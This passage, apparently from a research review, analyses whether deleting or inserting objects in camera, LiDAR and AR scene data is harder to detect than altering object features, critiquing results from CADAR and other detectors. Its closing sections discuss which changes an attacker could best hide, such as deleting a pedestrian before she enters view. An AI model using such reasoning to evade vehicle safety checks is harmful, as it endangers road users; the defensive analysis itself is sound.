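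ADC's attacks succeeded less often in images with more objects, which gives some support for context checks. The paper suggests that keeping many objects consistent at once is harder. Richer context should make this harder still, and Cai and colleagues note that their rule ignores an object's size, location and relation to the background. But SCEME already uses some of this information, and ADC usually got past it. The ADC paper concludes that modelling context robustly is still an open problem.

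### Comparing two accounts of the same scene

Another approach is to ask whether two models agree about what is in the scene, regardless of whether the combination is common. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on the same image. If the models report N_1 and N_2 objects, and M of these match in both location and class, their consistency score works out as

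C = 2M / (N_1 + N_2)

Each attack targeted one model at a time, with perturbations of up to 16 colour levels on 1,000 driving images. The best pair of models had a ROC-AUC of 99.9%, and every pair exceeded 85%.

These perturbations typically caused many false and missing objects at once. A single deletion would be much harder to notice. In the street scene, if the object detector misses the pedestrian but the segmentation model finds her, C is 8/9, or 0.89. According to the paper, a threshold of 0.75 would already cause false alarms on clean images, so a usable threshold would have to be lower, and this deletion would go undetected. If the intruder paints the pedestrian out, both models miss her and C stays at 1.

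Using two sensors avoids that last problem as long as the attacker controls only one of them. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, propose building a scene graph from each sensor and using the graphs to judge whether to trust the data. Their main example is an attack on LiDAR that shifts a vehicle's apparent position along the camera's line of sight. The false position still lines up with the vehicle in the camera image, so comparing only the boxes doesn't reveal the attack. They report shifts of more than 40 metres with an overlap above 0.9.

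In a basic implementation of the comparison, a vision-language model generated a scene graph from each camera image. For LiDAR, an object detector found bounding boxes, and simple geometric rules supplied relations such as "in front of", "next to" and "far from". The system then matched the nodes of the two graphs and looked for relations that disagreed.

In a CARLA simulator scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, an attack moved the van farther away in the LiDAR data. The relation between the van and the truck then differed between the two graphs, which exposed the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic also show two scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, one with a shifted pedestrian and one with a shifted van. They give no true or false positive rates, so these cases show only that the comparison can work.

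The comparison can detect the shift only if the shift changes a relation. If the van moved back ten metres without passing another object or crossing the threshold between "near" and "far", the graphs might still agree. A van alone on the road would have no relations to compare.

False alarms could be a bigger problem, because a vision-language model will sometimes describe a clean scene wrongly. Suppose that in a clean scene the two graphs have a 5% chance of disagreeing about each pair of objects, independently of the other pairs. Four objects form six pairs, so 26% of clean scenes with four objects would contain at least one disagreement. With ten objects, which form 45 pairs, the share would rise to 90%. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that noisy or incomplete graphs can lead to wrong conclusions, and suggest replacing the exhaustive comparison with one that accounts for uncertainty.

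They didn't test deletions or insertions, but the same comparison should help with both. If an intruder removed one cyclist from a group in the camera feed, the LiDAR graph would still contain all the riders, as long as the LiDAR could tell them apart. Simply comparing the two lists of objects would reveal the same discrepancy, so the relations matter mainly when both sensors report the same objects in different arrangements.

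Much of the design is still a proposal. Hallyburton and Pajic want to check each sensor's graph against a store of common-sense and physical knowledge, which could in principle catch the stop sign on the motorway without a second sensor. They also want to give less weight to objects and relations on which the graphs disagree during sensor fusion, the step that combines the sensors' data into one picture of the scene. They leave for future work checking the graphs over time and training scene graph generators that are fast enough to run in a moving car.

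## Are structural changes harder to detect than feature-level changes?

In the most direct comparison on video, the test of the augmented reality system CADAR, attacks that add or remove objects were slightly easier to detect than attacks that alter an object's features. There are good reasons to expect the opposite. A deleted object leaves no embedding to compare, and an inserted one has no history. The untouched objects still look normal, and real objects enter and leave all the time.

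All four premises are at least partly true, but some apply equally to feature-level changes and others apply only to deletions.

### A deleted object leaves no embedding

If an attack changes the pedestrian's appearance, an attack detector can measure how far her new embedding is from the earlier ones. Deleting her leaves no new embedding to measure, so the detector can register only that she is missing.

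How strongly a missing pedestrian suggests an attack depends on how often the system loses real pedestrians on clean video. Suppose a deletion attack always removes the pedestrian from the graph, and ordinary errors do so in 5% of clean frames. The pedestrian is then 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely to be missing from an attacked frame as from a clean one. If one frame in 1,000 is attacked, only about 2% of the frames with a missing pedestrian are attacked frames.

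Deletions are hard to confirm when the system's own errors come in long runs. If ordinary errors were independent, an object missing from five frames in a row would be about 3.2 million times as likely under attack as without one. The ratio falls to about 49 if each miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame.

An altered embedding can be much stronger evidence of an attack than a structural change, because it can lie far outside anything seen on clean video. But the attacker chooses how far to move it, and Chen and colleagues, who built CADAR, found that very subtle edits, such as changing a single character on a sign, remain difficult to detect. An attacker can't scale down a deletion in this way, because an object is either in the graph or not.

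The difficulty of detecting a hidden object also depends on whether the check covers regions where the object detector found nothing. SCEME, a context check that covers these regions, detected hidden objects slightly more reliably than misclassified ones on COCO images, but this result depends on the hidden object's pixels still being in the image. SCENE-BERT, which doesn't cover these regions, detected misclassified objects much more reliably than hidden ones.

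### An inserted object has no history

An attack detector can't compare an object with earlier, unaltered frames of it if the attack began when the object first appeared. This can happen with feature-level changes as well as structural ones. For example, a newly inserted pedestrian has no earlier frames, and a car that the object detector has labelled as a bus since it came into view was never labelled correctly.

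When earlier frames are clean, an injected object's absence from them can reveal it. The LiDAR check 3D-TC2 detected nearly all injected cars this way, but only about half of the injected pedestrians.

Without clean earlier frames, an attack detector can still examine the pixels, position and usually the motion of an inserted or relabelled object, but a deleted object has none of these. CADAR's rules therefore treat additions and removals differently. Every object in a video's first frame is new, so the rule for additions could flag an implausible one immediately. The rule for removals can't flag anything in that frame because it needs an object that was important in an earlier one.

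So the lack of a reference is a special problem for deletions. Insertions are in much the same position as feature-level changes.

### The other objects still look normal

Deleting the pedestrian from the street scene leaves four normal nodes, as does relabelling the car, so a score that averages over the whole scene will dilute either change.

Which change looks larger depends on how the attack detector compares graphs. One simple measure divides the number of triplets that two graphs share by the total number of distinct triplets across them. The original street graph has five triplets, of which three involve the pedestrian and three involve the car.

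| Change | Triplets compared with their class labels | Triplets compared without class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the pedestrian | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Relabel the car as a bus | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

A lower value means a larger difference. If the comparison uses labels, relabelling the car replaces three triplets with three new ones, so it looks like a bigger change than the deletion. If the comparison identifies objects by their tracks and ignores labels, relabelling changes nothing. So the fact that the other objects look normal doesn't show that structural attacks are harder to detect.

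### Real objects enter and leave

This is the strongest of the four premises. A car never turns into a bus, so if a tracked object's class changes, the system has misclassified it, the track has moved to another object, or someone has interfered. But a pedestrian may appear or disappear just by walking in or out of view.

If 60 people an hour walk through a camera's view, there are 2,880 real entries and exits a day. An attack detector that checks every appearance and disappearance would have to find an innocent explanation for all but one of them to raise at most one false alarm a day. Many are easy to explain because they happen at the edge of the picture or behind a vehicle. An attacker can exploit this by making a deletion look like an exit or an occlusion.

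Some features also change without an attack. Traffic lights change colour, electronic motorway signs display new text, and a car looks different in the shade. The premise therefore holds best for an object's class and for permanent markings, such as the text on a printed sign. It is weaker in scenes where objects rarely come and go. A control panel or an exit sign normally stays where it is, although it leaves a headset's view whenever the wearer turns away.

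### CADAR's results by type of attack

The August 2025 version of the CADAR paper gives separate results for two kinds of feature-level change (text, and appearance or position) and for removals and additions. The table shows accuracy followed by the F1 score, both in percent. The CADAR figures are per frame, and the others are per video.

| Attack | CADAR | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-o3 | 3D ResNet | ViViT |
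|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 80.2 / 74.9 | 66.7 / 71.8 | 62.5 / 56.6 | 12.5 / 22.2 | 50.0 / 44.4 |
| Visual | 82.3 / 76.1 | 66.7 / 77.8 | 23.8 / 29.4 | 57.1 / 72.7 | 28.6 / 33.3 |
| Removal | 83.0 / 86.3 | 81.0 / 69.4 | 76.2 / 66.7 | 57.1 / 34.7 | 71.4 / 47.6 |
| Addition | 82.1 / 83.6 | 90.5 / 88.4 | 61.9 / 55.3 | 42.8 / 31.6 | 14.3 / 20.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that removals and additions are "generally easier to detect". CADAR's accuracy offers little support for this. It is 2.8 points higher for removals than for text changes, but 0.2 points lower for additions than for visual changes. On average, it is only 1.3 points higher for the two structural attacks than for the two feature-level changes.

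Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The dataset has 41 removal videos and 40 text videos, and CADAR's detection tends to succeed or fail together on frames from the same video. If its accuracy varied between videos with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 4.4 points.

The gap is much larger in F1 scores, which are 7.5 to 11.4 points higher for the structural attacks. But an F1 score also depends on the share of frames that contain an attack. A detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 15% for every type of attack would have an accuracy of 83% and an F1 score of 77% if 35% of the frames were attacked. If 60% were attacked, its accuracy would be 82% and its F1 score would rise to 84%, even though the attacks would be no easier to detect.

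Something like this may have happened with CADAR. If the scores only distinguish attacked frames from clean ones, then with accuracy A and F1 score F, the share of all frames that are correctly flagged attacks is

TP = F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

This gives shares of 54% for removals and 30% for text changes. Missed attacks can add at most 1 − A to these shares, so attacked frames made up 54% to 71% of the removal videos and 30% to 49% of the text videos. This difference probably explains at least part of the gap in F1 scores.

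The accuracy gap is largest for videos that combine two attacks. CADAR scored 86.1% when an addition accompanied a removal and 67.0% when a text change accompanied a visual one. A detection counted as correct only if it identified both types, so it is odd that the 86.1% is higher than CADAR's accuracy on either removals or additions alone. The dataset has only 14 mixed videos in total, and the F1 scores, 75.2% and 69.7%, are much closer together.

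### What the other systems add

On average, the other four systems were also more accurate on structural attacks than on feature-level changes, by 26 points for GPT-o3, 19 for Gemini 2.5, 15 for 3D ResNet and 4 for ViViT. The two language models also had higher F1 scores on structural attacks, but the two trained classifiers had higher F1 scores on feature-level changes.

The individual results vary widely. GPT-o3 did worst on visual changes (23.8%), while Gemini did best on additions (90.5%). ViViT did worst on additions (14.3%), below the 20% expected from guessing among its five categories (the four attacks and no attack).

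These percentages probably come from very few videos. The trained classifiers' scores suggest that they were tested on only seven or eight videos of each type, in which case ViViT's 14.3% would be one video out of seven. The language models' scores are all multiples of 1/24 for text and 1/21 for the other types. This would fit three runs on the same seven or eight videos, but it could also mean 21 or 24 separate videos of each type.

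If ViViT was tested on seven videos of each type, it got five removals and one addition right. Even then, the difference is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time if both types were equally difficult and the total stayed at six correct answers.

GPT-o3's result of 23.8% on visual changes may also partly reflect confusion over the names of the attacks. The baselines had to name the type of attack, and the prompt for the two language models defines a visual modification to include moving an object or "removing it entirely", although removal is also a category of its own. If GPT-o3 noticed that a stop sign had moved but called this a removal, it would presumably get no credit. Which attacks are harder to detect might also differ for newer models.

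### How much clean history the checks need

Chen and colleagues also tested how CADAR's accuracy depends on the number of reference frames, which show the scene before the attack. They used 12 videos covering all the attack types, so there may have been only about three videos of each type.

| Attack | 3 reference frames | 11 reference frames |
|---|---|---|
| Text | about 55% | about 80% |
| Visual | about 50% | about 78% |
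| Removal and addition | above 80% | above 80% |

In another test, the module that smooths the language model's ratings and embeddings was switched off. After 12 frames, accuracy had fallen from about 83% to 69% for text changes and from about 81% to 55% for visual changes, but it stayed fairly stable for removals and additions.

They interpret both results as evidence that structural attacks are easier to detect. This is true for CADAR when it has only a few frames, but largely because of how CADAR is designed. To test for an altered object, CADAR has to estimate how much the object's embedding normally varies. Three observations can show variation in at most two directions, so the estimate is poor and the test will make many mistakes. CADAR tests for a removed or added object with a two-frame rule and a score, which don't require this estimate.

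The results also show that this gap narrows as CADAR gets more reference frames of the scene. With three frames, it detects structural attacks better than feature-level changes by at least 25 points, but with 11 it detects both almost equally well.

Removals are most likely to be harder to detect when the history contains no clean frames. Neither test covers this case, since even the shortest history has three. CADAR's accuracy on removals should collapse in that case, because no earlier frame would show the missing object.

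The main test has the same limitation, since its attacks start abruptly after clean frames and nobody tried to evade CADAR. Real objects also seldom enter or leave the videos filmed from a monitor, which removes the main source of false alarms about structural attacks. Some attacks remove an object by covering it with a virtual patch, which is visible and doesn't belong in the scene. But the roadside attack on pedestrians leaves only ordinary road, and the three image forensics models tested on its results did no better than chance.

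### Other evidence on both kinds of change

The August 2025 results are still the most detailed available on CADAR. In the abstract of the November revision, Chen and colleagues give no results by attack type, so they neither support nor withdraw the comparison.

In the smaller test in *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality*, a feature-level change, the altered route, ranked between two structural ones. The deleted map was furthest from normal, followed by the route and then the fake control panel. The map ranked first because missing objects receive a fixed score. The distances for the route (0.72 ± 0.08) and the panel (0.64 ± 0.05) are too close to rank with confidence, and the test had only one example of each.

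A related system, ViDDAR, looks for virtual content that blocks important parts of the real world. Duke I3T Lab's *New Publication* (2025) reports that it detected these obstruction attacks with more than 92% accuracy in under a second. This shows that a vision-language model can recognise one kind of removal well. It doesn't show whether structural changes are harder to detect than feature-level ones, because the figure covers only obstruction. An obstruction should also be easier to notice than a clean deletion, because it hides one object by adding another visible one.

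A fairer comparison would start both kinds of attack at the same point in the same videos, give them the same aim, and measure true positive rates at the same false positive rate. The videos would also need many objects that really enter and leave the scene. None of these studies meets all these conditions.

### When each answer holds

Whether structural changes are harder to detect seems to depend on what information the attack detector already has about the scene and on how plausible the result looks. The table combines the test results with the reasoning above, but its lower half is mostly inference because few experiments cover those cases.

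| Situation | Deleted object | Inserted object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change in a known scene where little moves | Easy | Easy | Easy if the change is large, hard if it is subtle |
| Change in a busy scene, after clean frames | Hard if it looks like an exit or an occlusion | Hard if the object enters as a real one would | Easier if the class or a permanent marking changes |
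| Change present from the start, made by fooling the object detector | Detectable if the check also examines regions with no reported object | Detectable if the region doesn't look like the reported class | Detectable if appearance or motion contradicts the label |
| Change present from the start, made by editing the video convincingly | Close to impossible without another source of evidence | Hard if the object fits the scene and moves normally | Hard if the new appearance is plausible |

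In the top row, structural attacks are no harder to detect than feature-level changes, and they are easier to detect than subtle ones. CADAR's videos roughly represent this situation. In the second row, real objects entering and leaving the scene make structural attacks harder to detect. In the bottom row, deletions are the hardest to detect, because an inserted or altered object is still there to examine.

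A map, a second camera or a LiDAR unit can serve as the trusted reference instead of earlier video, since each can indicate that an object should be present. With a trustworthy map of road signs, a deleted stop sign is easy to detect even if it has been missing from the video since the first frame. Pedestrians have no fixed position to map, so the system would need another sensor to detect that one had been deleted.

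An attacker can also choose whichever kind of change is easier to hide. For example, to make a car ignore a pedestrian, they could delete her from the scene graph or have the system label her as a post. A motion check would catch the false label when she walked across the road, but it would have no motion to check if she were deleted before she entered the view, so deletion is safer for the attacker.

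Removing a speed limit sign could be easier to detect than changing the limit it shows. If the car has a map that records where signs stand but not which limits they show, removing the sign contradicts the map, while changing 50 to 80 doesn't.
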